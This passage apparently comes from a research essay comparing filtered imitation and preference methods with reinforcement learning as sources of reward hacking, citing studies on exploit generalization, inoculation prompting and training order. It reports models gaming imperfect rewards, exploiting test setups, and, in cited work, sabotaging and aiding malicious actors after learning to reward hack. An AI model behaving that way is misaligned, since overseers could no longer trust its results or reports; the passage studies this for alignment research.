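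The curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning also fits these win rates well. But a quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence fits them about equally well, and their formula for best-of-n sampling has that form. The shape of the decline therefore doesn't show that these methods fail the way reinforcement learning does.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the failure to how weakly preference data constrain the model. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, and the data contain one vote for A over B and one for B over A. DPO's penalty is then lowest whenever A and B are equally likely. A model that gives A and B half the probability each meets this condition, but so does one that almost always answers C, which nobody rated. Imitating A and B would rule out the second model, because the imitation penalty depends on how likely each answer is, not only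 on how the two compare. Filtered imitation has this advantage only on prompts like those in the data.

### Labels instead of ratings

A developer can also score the training text instead of the model's output, as in pretraining with good and bad labels. In the discussion of Buck's post, RogerDearnaley suggested scoring the pretraining text, or samples from people or a weaker model, so that a very persuasive model could not influence its own ratings. The scorer then has to rate a fixed collection accurately, whereas in reinforcement learning it has to rate whatever a changing model writes, and training makes every answer it overrates more likely.

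Suppose half of all texts are labeled good, including an exploit that makes up one in every 10,000 texts. A model that matches the data would write the exploit once in 5,000 times when asked for good text. The optimum of KL-penalized reinforcement learning on the same labels has the same limit, because it can at most double the frequency of anything labeled good. Part of the protection therefore comes from having only two labels. Reinforcement learning without the penalty has no such limit, because a model that writes only the exploit earns the maximum reward.

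Critics reply that reinforcement learning also reinforces only what the model has produced, and that training on approved examples, like rewarding approval, can teach flattery. A classifier may also misjudge a plan unlike anything in its data. RogerDearnaley acknowledged that the method probably needs more ratings, because fewer of them concern the kind of text the finished model writes. The most serious limitation is that labels cannot pick out a skill missing from the data, and developers often use reinforcement learning to obtain such skills.

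### Comparing side effects

Most of the evidence so far comes from studies of one method at a time. A decisive experiment would train two copies of the same model with the same flawed scorer, one by filtered imitation and the other by reinforcement learning, stop both at the same score, and compare how they behave on other tasks.

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) started from a fine-tuned model and applied reinforcement learning with various imperfect rewards. On chart questions, a reward for correct formatting alone rose to 4.7 times its original level, while accuracy rose to only 1.1 times its original level. Filtering by format would probably not improve accuracy much either. But some of the trained models converged on templates that earned reward regardless of the input, while one round of filtering would have kept the original mix of well-formatted answers.

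Imitation can also spread exploits to new tasks without reinforcement learning, and how far they spread depends on the model. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes two open models fine-tuned on examples of exploits and tested on 13 new kinds. When told to look for exploits, both found about 35 percent of them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS 20B still used exploits in about 25 percent of cases, and Qwen 3 32B in under 5 percent. Expert iteration on exploitable tasks made GPT-3.5 Turbo exploit rewards 2.6 times as often on four held-out test sets.

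Broader misbehavior has followed both kinds of training. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes an experiment where fine-tuning on insecure code led models to give malicious advice and say that humans should be enslaved. It also describes work at Anthropic where learning to reward hack in production coding environments led models to sabotage and cooperate with malicious actors. Those models were also trained on synthetic documents. As the paper's title indicates, reinforcement learning alone led to reward hacking without such severe effects.

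Inoculation prompting, which openly asks for the exploit during training, seems to work for both methods. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found that reward hacking during reinforcement learning made models more misaligned on other tests. Inoculation prompting reduced this effect. In the perfect-labels experiment, which used filtered imitation, keeping the instruction to special-case tests prevented the increase in hacking. This suggests that, with either method, what a model learns from an exploit depends heavily on whether the instructions called for it.

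Developers often combine the methods, first training a model to imitate good behavior and then applying reinforcement learning. A cautious first stage can make the second less safe. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) found that training Qwen3-14B conservatively on fixed data amplified reward hacking when the model went on to learn online.
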